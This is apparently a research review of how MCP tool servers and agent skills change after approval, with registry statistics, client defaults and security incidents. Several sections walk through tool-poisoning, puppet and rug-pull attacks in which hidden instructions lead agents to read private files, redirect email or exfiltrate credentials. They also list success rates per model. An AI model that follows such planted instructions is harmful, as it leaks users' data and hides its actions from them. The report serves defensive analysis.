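| Cursor | Read the documentation | Could not be determined |

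None of the six products whose behaviour the researchers could determine asks for approval again, and the documentation of the other two describes no such check. Visual Studio Code identifies a tool by a label derived from its name, so a tool that gains new capabilities but keeps its name also keeps its approval.

The result is weaker evidence about finished products than "none of eight" suggests. The researchers ran only three toolkits and a scanner. A toolkit is a component, and a developer could reasonably expect the application built with it to handle approvals. Of the four applications that people use directly, the researchers read the code of one and relied on documentation for the other three. The survey does show that developers who build on the common toolkits get no re-approval step unless they add one. It also left out ChatGPT, whose comparison screen for custom servers shows changed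 definitions to an administrator.

In version 0.4.6, mcp-scan also stopped comparing tool descriptions. The comparison was a partial defence, since it would have caught a server that rewrote its instructions to the model.

### The vendors' case for default-allow

Vendors whose products allow new tools by default argue that this saves work and keeps agents up to date. When Microsoft announced the general release of MCP in Copilot Studio, it promised that agents would have the latest actions, "automatically updated as systems evolve", and need much less manual upkeep. Its example was a banking server that gives an agent new capabilities "without the overhead of manually configuring each action". Banking seems an odd choice because, although configuring each action is tedious, it is also when someone would notice that the agent can now make payments.

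Fetching the tool list live keeps agents up to date. With a packaged list, a harmless improvement to the tracker's search could take weeks to reach anyone, and with a frozen one, a renamed argument can stop an agent from working. A live list also lets a server offer different tools to different people, for example by showing the deletion tool only to project managers. Microsoft points out that a packaged list can't do this, because every user gets the same tools. A live list also lets a vendor that discovers a dangerous fault in a tool withdraw it almost at once.

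But most of these benefits don't require new tools to be on by default. OpenAI's plugin system removes withdrawn tools after the next scan but holds back new ones that have not passed. A client could also fetch a live tool list for each user and hide any tools the administrator hasn't approved. The broken calls in ChatGPT come partly from the lack of an alert, which OpenAI could add while keeping the frozen snapshot.

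Default-allow saves the administrator the time of deciding on each new tool, which does the company no harm if the administrator would have approved the tool anyway. Administrators would usually approve a tool that only searches or reads. Some companies would refuse `share_file`, and default-allow harms those companies. A team with one tracker saves two decisions in six weeks. A company with hundreds of servers would save far more, and its administrators might otherwise approve everything without reading it.

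Enabling only new read actions seems the best compromise among the available defaults. It lets most routine improvements through but leaves tools that can delete or send something disabled. However, it depends on someone having correctly labeled which actions read and which write, and a new read tool can still expose confidential data to an agent that has another way to send it out.

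## How often do tool servers change, and how much do they add?

A product's default matters more when vendors change their servers often. Two large studies of the MCP registry found that most entries stay the same for months, while a small group changes repeatedly. But registry entries hold no tool definitions, so neither study could count new tools. Another research team installed thousands of old server versions and found that servers tend to gain tools as vendors update them.

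### Changes between published versions

Every change to a registry entry creates a new version, so Kraishan looked only at the 8,900 servers with at least two versions, or 41 percent of the 21,643 in the registry. That share is consistent with API Evangelist's *agent surface change*, which reports that 59.5 percent of registered servers published only once.

Kraishan compared the description, packages and remote addresses of each server version with those of the version before it, making 37,160 comparisons. At least one of these fields had changed in 4,547 servers, or 51.1 percent. In 40.6 percent of servers, there was what the census calls a silent change, where the server's identifiers stayed the same while its description or destination changed. Silent change differs from silent expansion because a server can rewrite its description without giving an agent any new power.

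| Change between versions | Servers | Share of the 8,900 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrote the description | 3,242 | 36.4% |
| Added a package | 991 | 11.1% |
| Added a remote address | 924 | 10.4% |
| Removed a package | 840 | 9.4% |
| Removed a remote address | 586 | 6.6% |
| Moved a remote address to another host | 370 | 4.2% |

A server can appear in several rows. Kraishan counts every rewritten description as a silent change, and about nine in ten of the servers with a silent change had rewritten theirs. The census doesn't separate rewrites that describe a new deletion tool from those that correct a spelling mistake, so the 40.6 percent figure is weak evidence of how often agents gain powers. The 370 moves to another host carry the takeover risk described earlier. Their number doesn't depend on a few very active publishers, because capping every server at 20 comparisons barely changed the share,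 even though one server had published 1,159 versions.

Among the servers that changed, the median time to the first change was zero days. Kraishan concludes that what a user reviewed at installation had typically changed by the end of the same day. This conclusion seems too strong. If the time is measured from when a server is first published, the conclusion holds only for someone who installs the server that day, and many of these quick changes are probably publishers fixing mistakes in a new entry.

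### Silent changes and security weaknesses

Kraishan also scanned the source code of 14,353 servers for patterns that suggest a security weakness. Among the 6,699 servers that had published several versions, those with a silent change had 2.96 times the odds of a high-severity finding compared with those without one (95 percent confidence interval, 2.56 to 3.42).

The odds are the number of servers with a finding divided by the number without one. If 10 of every 100 servers without a silent change have a finding, their odds are 10/90, or 0.11. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 2.96 gives odds of 0.33 for servers with a silent change, or about 25 in every 100. A server with a silent change is then about two and a half times as likely to have a finding, so the odds ratio slightly overstates the difference in risk.

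The census can't show that silent drift causes weaknesses. Kraishan acknowledges this in the paper, although its conclusion that silent drift "triples the odds" sounds causal. The scanner examined each server's code once, so nobody knows whether a weakness appeared before or after the silent change. Kraishan attributes both to disorganised development.

Server size and age could also account for part of the association, because the 2.96 figure isn't adjusted for either. An older server's description has had more time to change, and a larger server has more code for the scanner to flag. In a separate analysis of all the scanned servers, Kraishan found that both larger and older servers had higher odds of a high-severity finding.

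The findings are also uncertain. Kraishan checked 294 of them by hand and judged 56 percent correct. Most of the high-severity findings concern servers that accept network connections without proper authentication, a flaw with no obvious link to rewriting a description. The scanner found no overt instructions to the model in any server's tool descriptions, though it would have missed disguised ones. A company could still use frequent silent changes as an easy way to choose which servers' code to inspect, but it shouldn't expect a server to become safer if the vendor stops rewriting the description.

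### Registry entries over 89 days

In *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, Bharti (2026) tracked the registry through 120 snapshots taken between 30 April and 28 July 2026, while it grew from 3,510 servers to 18,966. For each server in each snapshot, Bharti computed a fingerprint of the whole entry and another of the description alone. Bharti runs a commercial scanner of MCP servers and so has an interest in the subject, but released the data and code behind the main results.

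Of the 18,748 servers that appeared in enough snapshots, 14,096 (75.2 percent) never changed. Another 2,183 changed once, and 350 changed ten times or more. The 5 percent of servers that changed most often accounted for 61 percent of all changes.

Bharti found that, on average, 11.9 percent of the servers in the registry on a given day changed at some point in the next 30 days. The figure looks fairly stable, since three periods that did not overlap gave 11.4, 11.9 and 12.3 percent. After 89 days the share had reached 19.1 percent, but that estimate covers only servers from the registry's smaller, early population.

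New servers change more often than established ones. Bharti followed 5,594 servers from their arrival and counted 20.2 changes per 1,000 server-days in the first week (a server-day is one server observed for one day). By the tenth week, the rate had fallen to 6.9.

### Why the daily rate gives the wrong answer

On a typical day, 1.47 percent of entries changed. The share of servers that Bharti found had changed after a month was a third of what this rate would predict if every server had the same chance of changing each day. At the unrounded daily rate of 0.01465, the chance of a server staying the same for 30 days in a row would be 0.98535³⁰, or 0.642, so 35.8 percent of servers would have changed by the end of the month.

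The calculation is wrong because it assumes that all servers are equally likely to change each day, regardless of whether they changed the day before. If 1,000 servers have a total of about 15 changes a day, there will be roughly 440 changes in 30 days, but the number of servers affected depends on how those changes are spread among them.

| How the 440 changes fall | Servers changed after 30 days |
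|---|---|
| The same 15 servers change every day | 15 |
| Each day's changes fall on random servers | 358 |
| No server changes twice | 440 |
| Bharti's measured share, applied to 1,000 servers | 119 |

The measured result lies between the first two rows because some vendors publish very often and most rarely do. Over the whole study, 15,805 changes came from only 4,652 servers, an average of 3.4 each. New servers probably widen the gap too, because they raise the daily rate, but a server that joins halfway through the month is not in Bharti's starting group.

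For a company with 100 approved servers, the compounded rate implies 36 changed entries a month, when the actual number would be about 12. It also implies that half of all entries would be out of date after about 47 days, but fewer than a fifth had changed after 89 days. A company that planned its reviews around the higher figure might give up on them as unworkable. Most changes would come from a few busy vendors, but Bharti also found that rechecking only the servers with a history of changes would miss most later changes.

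### Half of servers or a quarter?

Kraishan's 51.1 percent and Bharti's 24.8 percent have different denominators. Kraishan left out servers with a single version, which could not have changed. If we include them, the 4,547 changed servers are 21 percent of all 21,643, close to Bharti's figure.

The two figures match partly by luck, because the differences between the studies' methods seem to roughly cancel out. Bharti's fingerprint covers the whole entry, apparently including the version number, so even a routine release counts as a change. Kraishan compared only three fields, which should produce a lower figure, but did so over up to eleven months instead of three, which should produce a higher one.

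Descriptions allow a fairer comparison, since both researchers tracked them separately. In Kraishan's data, the descriptions of 15 percent of all registered servers had changed at some point. Bharti found that 6.9 percent changed within 89 days. The two figures are compatible because Kraishan's covers a longer period, and they suggest that most servers' public descriptions change slowly.

The registry also contains many servers that probably nobody uses. Afsar picked 400 npm servers from the registry at random and tried to start each one once, without credentials or repairs (*What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, 2026). Only 48.8 percent completed the initial exchange with the client. Another 13.3 percent needed credentials, and 37.5 percent failed to start properly. Abandoned servers are unlikely to publish updates, so they add to the three-quarters that Bharti found unchanged.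 The servers that companies actually approve may well change more often than the registry as a whole.

### The missing tool lists

Kraishan and Bharti had no tool lists to compare, so both would count the project tracker as unchanged after it added `delete_issue` and `share_file`, unless its vendor also published a changed registry entry. Bharti warns against assuming that the stable three-quarters are safe to leave unchecked, and notes that nobody has measured how often live tools need rechecking.

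This gap is growing because more of the registry's servers are ones that vendors can change without publishing anything. According to Afsar, servers available only at a remote address rose from 42.6 to 49.7 percent of the registry between 14 July and 22 August 2026, overtaking those that users can only install locally. Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry* states that the registry does not support private servers, so neither study covers agents connected to a company's in-house payroll or customer database.

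Some vendors publish a record of changes to their live tool lists. The *MCP tool catalog changelog* (2026) from Coralogix, a software monitoring company, starts with 57 tools on 16 July. A week later the company had added three tools and removed 13, including one that deleted evaluations. This is only one server, but a registry entry can't show these 16 changes to an agent's options in seven days.

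### Tools gained and lost

For *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) downloaded the version histories of 1,461 npm packages and kept the 515 servers they could get to run, which had 9,273 versions in total. As vendors released new versions, the average number of tools per server rose, and so did the number of arguments and the length of the descriptions.

By the latest version, vendors had also modified 32.5 percent of the tools in the servers' initial versions and removed 22.1 percent, for a total of 54.6 percent. An administrator who approved one of these servers at its first release would, on average, have reviewed fewer than half of the original tools in their current form, and none of the tools added since. "Modified" includes tools with only a reworded description. The figures compare each server's first and latest versions, however far apart, so they can't be converted to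 a monthly rate.

These servers also average 18 versions each, whereas most servers in the registry have only one. The results therefore describe servers that their vendors keep developing, which are probably more like the tracker in the example than like a typical registry entry.

Liu and colleagues also classified the changes, both in the npm packages and in servers on Smithery, a platform that hosts MCP servers remotely. The six most common kinds were the same in both groups and included new tools and new optional arguments. Vendors of npm packages mostly added tools or reworded tool descriptions, while those on Smithery tended to add optional arguments and reword argument descriptions. If that pattern holds more widely, remote servers often grow by expanding existing tools.

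Other counts also suggest growth, though none comes from a representative sample. In a pilot on 39 packages, Ameur and colleagues counted 907 added tools across 565 pairs of successive releases, or about 1.6 per release. Bharti found 861 servers whose registry descriptions included a tool count. Over the 89 days, vendors raised these counts 248 times and lowered them 17 times, for a net gain of 2,435 tools. The median change was only 11 percent, but one server's stated count went from 8 to 27 in a day. Vendors write these descriptions to advertise their servers and have more reason to announce a new tool than a discontinued one, so the ratio of increases to decreases probably exaggerates the trend.

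The median server that Afsar managed to start had 8 tools, and one had 300. A person can easily read eight definitions when approving a server. If that server later grows from 8 tools to 27, it adds 19 definitions, more than twice as many as the original review covered.

Even a complete history of tool definitions would miss changes in behaviour that the definitions don't show. *When Valid Tool Calls Change Meaning* (2026) shows that two releases of a server can handle the same call with different security effects, even when their definitions match. There is little evidence on how often this happens. In the *ProbeID* test, four tools changed behaviour within a day, but three of them belonged to a weather server, whose answers are expected to change.

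Remote servers also stop working. Liu and colleagues tested 1,869 servers on Smithery every week for three months, and the share that worked fell from 72.7 to 52.0 percent. They attribute the decline to updates that broke compatibility. The errors they recorded were mostly "Bad Request" and "Internal Server Error", which fit that explanation but could also come from neglected servers.

### How well agents work on changed servers

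Liu and colleagues also tested whether server changes make agents perform worse. They used 123 of the servers and 201 tasks generated by a language model. In one task, the agent had to find morning trains from Beijing to Shanghai and add them to a travel plan. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, rewrote the servers' code in up to five rounds, copying the kinds of change seen in real releases. Twelve models attempted the tasks on the original servers and on the versions produced after three and five rounds, and a separate model scored the results from 1 to 10.

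| Model | Original servers | After five rounds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 7.23 | 6.24 | −13.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.22 | 6.18 | −14.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7.15 | 6.77 | −5.3% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 5.05 | 5.16 | +2.2% |

The train task shows how a small edit can lower an agent's score. On the original server, the agent searched for all trains between the two cities and got a perfect score. A rewritten argument description then mentioned that another tool could look up station codes. The agent looked up the codes and searched between only one station in each city, so it missed the other trains and its score fell to 5.

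Adding tools lowered scores the most, by an average of 0.96 points, compared with 0.81 for rewriting tool descriptions and 0.13 for removing tools. New tools can therefore make an agent less reliable even if the tools themselves are harmless. Planning and reasoning errors each rose by about a third, while mistakes in the form of the agents' calls did not increase much.

The reason the scores fell is less clear. Each agent received the current definitions at the start of a task, so it had no established workflow for the changes to disrupt, though Liu and colleagues describe the changes as disruptive in this way. Longer tool lists and wordier descriptions may make the tasks harder. Claude Opus 4.5 may also have made worse changes than a human developer would have.

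To check the result against real releases, the researchers ran 86 tasks on 50 historical server versions. GPT-5.4 scored 7.56 on the current versions and 6.63 on the historical ones, a drop of 12.3 percent, and both Claude models also did worse on the historical versions. The researchers take this as confirmation, but if updates made servers harder to use, the agents should have done better on the old versions. A likelier explanation is that the tasks were written for the current tools, some of which the old versions lacked. The test shows that an agent can do worse when a task and a server version don't match, which could also happen to a team that keeps an old version while its tasks change.

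## What harm has followed from unreviewed changes?

The clearest case of a tool server becoming malicious is postmark-mcp, an email server that began sending copies of users' messages to an outsider in September 2025. In 2026, attackers made similar changes to other software that agents depend on. No published case is known in which an honest vendor added a tool and an agent then did damage with it.

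Much of the concern about changing servers comes from laboratory demonstrations and from flaws researchers found in products. A demonstration proves that an attack can work under conditions the researchers chose. A flaw in a released product means real users were exposed, but not that anyone attacked them. Only an incident shows actual harm, and even then the number of victims may be a guess.

### Demonstrations on agents

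Invariant Labs' *MCP Security Notification* (1 April 2025) describes a "rug pull", in which a malicious server rewrites a tool's description after the user has approved it. The new description contains instructions to the model that the user may never see. The security company calls hiding instructions in this way "tool poisoning".

Invariant Labs tested poisoned tool descriptions on Cursor in two experiments. In the first, the description of a tool for adding two numbers contained hidden instructions to read private files and pass their contents along with the numbers, and Cursor's agent did so. Cursor asked the user to confirm the call, but its dialog did not show the full arguments. In the second, the adding tool's description contained instructions for using a trusted server's email tool. The agent sent every email to the attacker, even when the user had named another recipient.

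Both experiments included the harmful text from the start, so they don't test whether a user would notice a later change to a description. *ETDI* (2025), which proposes a defence against rug pulls, relies on a hypothetical example of a wallpaper tool that starts uploading people's financial documents while still labelled version 1.0.

Song, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Protocol*, measured how often such attacks succeed, but they didn't test changes made after approval either. They tried three kinds of attack on five models, apparently 30 times for each combination. Tool-poisoning attacks put instructions in the description of the tool the user wanted. Puppet attacks used one server's description to misdirect a tool on another server, as in the email experiment. In the third kind, a harmless server fetched outside content that contained instructions.

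| Model | Tool poisoning | Puppet attack | Malicious outside content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 90% | 90% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 87% | 70% | 93% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 80% | 77% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 47% | 0% | 83% |
| LLaMA 3.1 70B | 10% | 23% | 53% |
| Average | 64% | 52% | 81% |

None of these is a success rate for rug pulls. Song and colleagues left rug pulls out because, once the description has changed, the attack works in the same way as tool poisoning or a puppet attack. Their reasoning treats the chance of success as a product:

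P(rug pull succeeds) = P(changed description reaches the model) × P(model follows it)

The table estimates only the second factor, and the first factor depends on the client. It is close to 1 for the toolkits that Ameur and colleagues tested, which by default accept a changed definition without comparing it with the old one. For a custom server in ChatGPT, it is close to 0 until an administrator publishes the change. The table's rates may therefore be reasonable for an application built on one of those toolkits, but they are far too high for ChatGPT's custom servers.

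The results also vary widely between models. GPT-4o refused every puppet attack. Song and colleagues attribute LLaMA's low rates mostly to poor tool use rather than caution. All five models are more than a year and a half old, so the averages are a poor guide to how current agents would respond.

The same researchers tested whether people could spot malicious servers. They built a mock catalogue of 13 servers, four of them malicious, including one designed for a rug pull. When 20 participants chose servers for a travel-planning agent, 15 picked at least one malicious server. After the researchers told them that four of the servers were malicious, one participant found all four and eight found none. Only one correctly explained how the rug pull worked.

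Song and colleagues also submitted a fake weather server to three public catalogues, with documentation that described it as a simulated attack. All three accepted it, and one, Glama, labelled it "safe to use". The server's supposedly malicious function did nothing harmful, so a scanner that looked only for harmful code would have been right to pass it, but it seems nobody at the catalogues read the documentation.

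A more recent test found that servers did change, though no attacker was involved. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the security company Corelight found pinned servers silently pulling in new dependencies, the other packages that their code relies on.

### A flaw in Cursor's approvals

In July 2025, researchers at the security company Check Point found that Cursor kept trusting a server after someone replaced the command that starts it. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-54136 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

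A Cursor project can include a file that lists local tool servers, and teams often share this file through a code repository. Each entry has a name, a command to run and the command's arguments. Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025) explain in *CVE-2025-54136* that Cursor asked the user to approve each entry when it first appeared, but tied the approval only to the entry's name. A colleague, or someone who had stolen a colleague's account, could add a harmless entry, wait for others to approve it and then change the command. Every time the victim opened the project, Cursor ran the new command without asking. In their test, the researchers gained remote control of the victim's machine.

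Check Point reported the flaw on 16 July, and Cursor fixed it in version 1.3, released on 29 July. Cursor didn't mention the fix in the release notes, but the researchers confirmed by testing that any change to an entry, even an added space, now triggers a new approval prompt. The changed server can't run until the user accepts it.

This is stronger evidence than a laboratory attack with a poisoned tool, because the flaw was in a product that many developers used and it broke an approval step they had reason to rely on. But there is no sign that anyone exploited it. MITRE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 7.2 out of 10 and notes that an attacker needs write access to the shared repository or to files on the victim's machine. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added an assessment on 4 August 2025 that lists exploitation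 as "none". Check Point published its technical account the next day, so the assessment doesn't cover any exploitation after publication.

The fix protects the entry in the file, but the program it points to can still change. An `npx -y` command stays the same when the package's developer releases a new version, so Cursor doesn't ask the user about the update. Cursor also doesn't ask when a remote server changes but keeps the same web address.

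### The server that copied emails

Postmark, which sends email for other businesses, had published code for an MCP server on GitHub but not on npm. An outside developer copied the code and published it on npm under the same name, postmark-mcp. In version 1.0.16, the developer added one line that sent a blind copy of every email to an outside address.

The security company Koi found the change when its software flagged the new version as suspicious. Koi says that versions up to 1.0.15 worked as advertised and that only that line changed in 1.0.16. Koi contacted the developer, who didn't reply but deleted the package from npm. The deletion didn't protect people who had already installed it. Postmark confirmed that it had no part in the package and advised users to remove it and consider replacing any passwords or keys they had sent by email.

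This was a hidden behaviour change. The email tool presumably kept its name, description and arguments, so a client that compared tool definitions would have found no difference. The model had nothing to refuse, because it asked the server to email one person and the server added a second recipient. The success rates that Song and colleagues measured therefore don't apply to this kind of attack, which works equally well on a cautious model.

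The harm is real, but its size is uncertain. Koi estimated that the attacker received between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day, but acknowledged that it was guessing. It assumed that 20 percent of the package's 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, that each of those 300 downloads represented a different organisation, and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day. The true figure could be much lower, because one organisation can download a package many times and automated systems download packages that nobody uses.

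According to The Hacker News (2025), a security news site, the developer uploaded the package on 15 September 2025 and released the malicious version, 1.0.16, on 17 September. Users had at most two days with a harmless version, which doesn't fit very well with Koi's and Postmark's accounts of an attacker who patiently built up trust. The package had 1,643 downloads in all, and many users may have installed the malicious version first. For those users, nothing changed after approval, because the server they approved was already stealing email.

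OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), an entry in a public database of malicious packages, also records that the package turned malicious in version 1.0.16. The case is firm evidence that a developer has used an update to turn a working tool server against its users. It is weaker evidence for the slow rug pull researchers had warned about, in which a company relies on a server for months before the attack.

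### Cases from 2026

A closer match to that slow attack appeared in the summer of 2026, but it involved agent skills instead of tool servers. A skill is a set of instructions an agent uses to do a task. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* describes attackers who copied existing skills and published them under similar names on skills.sh, a public catalogue run by the cloud company Vercel. The copies were harmless at first. After many downloads, the attackers added instructions for agents to collect passwords, access keys and other credentials and send them out.

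Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* reports that the attackers' system for collecting credentials was live when researchers ran the skills in a test environment. The install counters for these skills totaled more than 1.7 million, but a person who installed several skills was counted once for each. Zenity couldn't say how many people had lost data. It is also unclear how many users installed a harmless version and later received the harmful one. Vercel and Microsoft removed the skills they knew about, but users still had to delete the copies on their own machines.

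In the autumn, an attacker reached the agent software itself. *Official Claude Code Extension on Cursor Marketplace Trojanized with Persistent SSH Backdoor* (The Hacker News, 2026) describes a compromised Claude Code extension that added a key letting an outsider log in to the machine, set itself up to keep running, and sent out details of the computer. Version 2.1.314 later replaced it. *Malicious Claude Code Extension Served in Cursor Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) adds that the extension tried to open a hidden connection back into the machine. As with hijacked browser extensions, the attacker used a name people already trusted.

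Other attackers publish servers that are malicious from the start. The Hacker News' *Fake MCP Servers on GitHub Target Claude and Cursor Users* (December 2026) covers servers that posed as tools for cryptocurrency exchanges. On Windows, they launched data-stealing malware before the agent had made its first tool call. These victims needed a better check before installation, and checking for later changes would not have helped them.

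All of these cases were malicious. The tracker example remains hypothetical as far as published incidents go.

Reports can blur the difference between possible attacks and actual ones. Shen and colleagues describe two "real-world incidents" in their catalogue of MCP threats, but neither depended on a server changing after approval. One is only a disclosed flaw in a connection program called mcp-remote. In the other, an agent read a malicious file in a public GitHub repository and leaked private data. They also count a threat as validated if someone has carried it out in a laboratory, so their entry for rug pulls is not evidence of harm to users.

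### What the census could not see

The best evidence that attacks are rare is that Kraishan's scan of 14,353 servers found no overtly poisoned tool descriptions. The 95 percent confidence interval runs up to 0.027 percent, or about four servers. When a search of *n* servers finds none, the formula that Kraishan uses gives an upper limit of

*z*² / (*n* + *z*²) = 1.96² / (14,353 + 1.96²) = 0.00027

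This limit allows for chance, but it is valid only if the scanner would recognise every poisoned description and had descriptions to read for every server. Kraishan recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of 13,051 code repositories, and the patterns for tool poisoning apply only to those definitions. Using 4,238 for *n* raises the upper limit to 0.09 percent. That is still fewer than one in a thousand, so crude poisoning seems to be rare in the official registry.

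A pattern scanner finds only wording its author anticipated. For tool poisoning, Kraishan used four patterns that match text telling the model to ignore earlier instructions, hide its actions from the user or read credential files, as well as the emphasis tags used in published attacks. Kraishan's hand checks could not test these patterns because there were no findings of tool poisoning to check, so we don't know what share of poisoned descriptions the scanner would catch.

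The scanner would also have missed postmark-mcp. The added line contained no instruction to the model, and none of the scanner's eight categories covers an extra email recipient. Kraishan read source code on GitHub, but the postmark-mcp attacker published the altered copy on npm. The census didn't run any servers or contact live ones, so it couldn't detect a remote server that behaves differently from its public code. It also couldn't identify a server that would become malicious only later.

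Zenity (2026) describes the same weakness in scanners for skills. A skill can look harmless when scanned, then fetch harmful instructions from the web when an agent runs it. One malicious skill reached more than 250,000 installs over several months before anyone detected it. The limits of scanning are real, though Zenity has a reason to stress them because it offers a service that catches such skills by running them.

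The census also covers only the official registry. Shen and colleagues cite user reports of poisoned descriptions, but these concern the Smithery and Glama catalogues, so they don't conflict with Kraishan's result.

### Hypothetical or poorly observed?

In the two years MCP has existed, postmark-mcp appears to be the only well-documented tool server that became malicious after its release, which gives some support to the view that the danger is mostly hypothetical. Kraishan concludes from the census that careless defaults, such as the missing authentication in an estimated 7 percent of scanned servers, are a bigger problem today than exotic attacks.

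Rug pulls are rarely reported, but they are not difficult to carry out. Collin Abidi, a machine learning engineer at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, told ReversingLabs, a security company, that it took about ten minutes to get most of the way to publishing a tool that could manipulate an agent, and that it would not be hard to slip malicious content into a later update. If the attack is this easy, reports must be rare either because attackers have better options or because most cases go unseen.

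An attacker who can steal from victims on the first day, as with the fake cryptocurrency servers, has little reason to maintain a useful product for months. But a harmless period can attract more victims, which seems to be why the attackers on skills.sh waited for their download counts to rise.

Some cases also probably go unseen. In every incident above, the attacker changed something that users download, so researchers could get a copy and examine it. Koi found the extra line in postmark-mcp because its software examined the new version. If the operator of a remote email server added the same line for a week and then removed it, outsiders would have no code to inspect. About half of the servers in the registry were remote-only in August 2026, and the lack of reported attacks on their users is weak evidence that none occurred.

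Damage from a non-malicious update would be even harder to recognise. If an agent used a new `delete_issue` tool by mistake, the tool would have worked as its vendor intended, so security companies would find no malware and vulnerability catalogues would have no flaw to list. The team might blame the model, or the colleague whose name appears in the tracker's history, without learning that the tool was new. Frequent disasters seem unlikely, because a disastrous loss would probably have become public by now, but smaller losses could be common without leaving any public record.

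## How do browsers handle extensions that ask for more?

Browser makers faced this problem years before tool servers existed. An extension is a small program, usually from an outside developer, that adds a feature to a browser, such as blocking advertisements. The user approves it once, and the browser installs updates automatically. If an update triggers a new permission warning, Chrome disables the extension until the user accepts the new permissions, a safeguard that MCP lacks. This catches many extensions that ask for more access, but it doesn't catch extensions that start misusing the access they already have.

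### From installation to update

Every Chrome extension includes a file called the manifest, in which the developer declares the permissions it needs. Some permissions unlock browser functions, such as reading the browsing history. Others, called host permissions, cover websites, as Google's *Declare permissions* explains. An extension that changes the colours of one news site might declare:

```json
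{
  "manifest_version": 3,
  "name": "News Colours",
  "version": "1.0",
  "permissions": ["storage"],
  "host_permissions": ["https://news.example/*"]
}
```

When a user installs an extension that asks for access to a site, Chrome warns that the extension can read and change data on that site. If the user accepts, Chrome stores the permissions as the "granted" set. *Extension Permissions*, part of the documentation for Chrome's underlying code, Chromium, describes this set as the most the extension may have.

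Suppose version 2 asks for access to every website. Chrome downloads the update and compares the warnings its permissions would produce with the warnings for the granted set. Access to all sites is new, so Chrome disables the extension and notifies the user. If the user agrees, Chrome turns the extension back on and adds the new permission to the granted set. Otherwise the extension stays off.

Chrome compares the warnings and not the permissions themselves. If *W*(*G*) is the set of warnings that the user's past grants cover and *W*(*N*) is the set that the new version requires, an update goes through without a prompt when, roughly, *W*(*N*) ⊆ *W*(*G*). Chromium's developers chose this method because they want to show as few warnings as possible while keeping them accurate. It lets several kinds of change through:

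| Change in the update | Chrome's response |
|---|---|
| Adds a required permission with a new warning | Disables the extension until the user accepts |
| Adds a permission that has no warning, such as `storage` | Lets the update through |
| Adds access to the user's most visited sites, when the user has already granted the full browsing history | Lets the update through |
| Restores a permission that an earlier version had | Lets the update through for users who granted it then |
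| Adds an optional permission | Lets the update through, but may ask when the extension requests the permission |
| Changes only the code | Lets the update through |

Some of these gaps are sensible. A user who has shared their whole browsing history gives up nothing more by sharing a list of their favourite sites. Restoring an old permission is riskier, because someone who granted it two years ago may not remember doing so.

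Optional permissions let a developer postpone a permission request until the extension is running. The extension can then make the request only in response to a user action, such as clicking a button. Google recommends optional permissions partly because the user can see what the permission is for, and partly because adding one in an update never disables the extension. If an extension gives up an optional permission and later requests it again, Chrome usually restores it without asking the user. A few powerful permissions, including control of the browser's proxy settings, can't be optional.

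Firefox asks the user before it installs an update that needs new permissions. If the user declines, the previous version stays installed and keeps working, according to Mozilla's *Requesting the right permissions*. Users can therefore refuse the new access without losing the extension, but they also miss any security fixes in the update. Mozilla's developers also wrote in *Extensions in Firefox 77* (2020) that repeated permission requests could overwhelm users.

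Firefox also has permissions that never produce a warning, including those for reading cookies and monitoring web requests. They generally work only on sites the extension can already access, so the only warning users get is the earlier one about those sites. Before version 97, a flaw listed in Launchpad's *CVE 2022-22754* let some extensions update themselves and gain new permissions without prompting the user.

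### Access to every website

If an extension can already read and change every page a user visits, an update can make it collect passwords as the user types them or alter a bank's payment page without needing a new permission. Chrome may also show fewer warnings for such an extension. According to Google's *Permission warning guidelines*, the warning for the `tabs` permission doesn't appear if the extension also requests access to all websites.

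Many extensions ask for more permissions than they need. In *Are chrome extensions compliant with the spirit of least privilege?*, Picazo-Sanchez, Ortiz-Martin and colleagues (2022) found that only 39.8 percent of the Chrome extensions they analysed complied with the principle of least privilege, under which a program should have only the access its work requires. Many developers of the rest may just be careless. But Pantelaios, Nikiforakis and Kapravelos (2020) point out in *You've Changed* that a developer can also ask for extra permissions at the start to avoid prompting users later.

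### The Cyberhaven compromise

On 24 December 2024, an employee of Cyberhaven, a company that helps businesses prevent data leaks, clicked a link in a phishing email and authorised an outside application called "Privacy Policy Extension". This let the attacker publish on the Chrome Web Store in the company's name without the employee's password. The attacker added malicious code to a copy of Cyberhaven's own extension and uploaded it as version 24.10.4. According to Cyberhaven (2024), the update passed the store's usual security review.

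The new code fetched a configuration file from the attacker's server, and the file named the websites to target. On the machines that Cyberhaven examined, the target was Facebook. The extension collected access tokens, cookies and details of users' advertising accounts, and it looked for QR codes that might help the attacker get past login checks.

The code was active for about 25 hours, from 1:32 a.m. UTC on 25 December to 2:50 a.m. the next day, according to TechRadar's *Google Chrome extensions targeted by hackers to steal user passwords*. Only browsers that updated automatically in that time received it. Cyberhaven detected the compromise late on 25 December and removed the package within an hour.

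Booz Allen Hamilton, which investigated for Cyberhaven, identified more than 30 other extensions that the same campaign may have compromised. Cyberhaven's *Final analysis* (2025) reports that these extensions had more than 2.6 million users combined. All of those users could have received malicious code, but probably far fewer lost data.

Neither of Cyberhaven's two technical reports mentions a permission prompt, and there probably wasn't one. According to SiliconANGLE's *Hackers compromise Chrome extensions with 400,000+ users* (2024), the extension was meant to detect employees copying company files into insecure online tools, so it presumably already had access to a wide range of sites.

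In response, Cyberhaven planned to host the extension itself, check its integrity on customers' machines and let customers control when updates arrive. The company complained that the Chrome Web Store gave it few ways to control or monitor publishing.

A similar attack followed exactly a year later, on 24 December 2025, when someone published a malicious version of the extension for Trust Wallet, a cryptocurrency wallet. Users reported emptied wallets the next day, and the company released a clean version on 26 December, according to Koi's *Trust Wallet Binance compromised*. Trust Wallet had not yet established how the attacker published the update.

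### The ShadyPanda campaign

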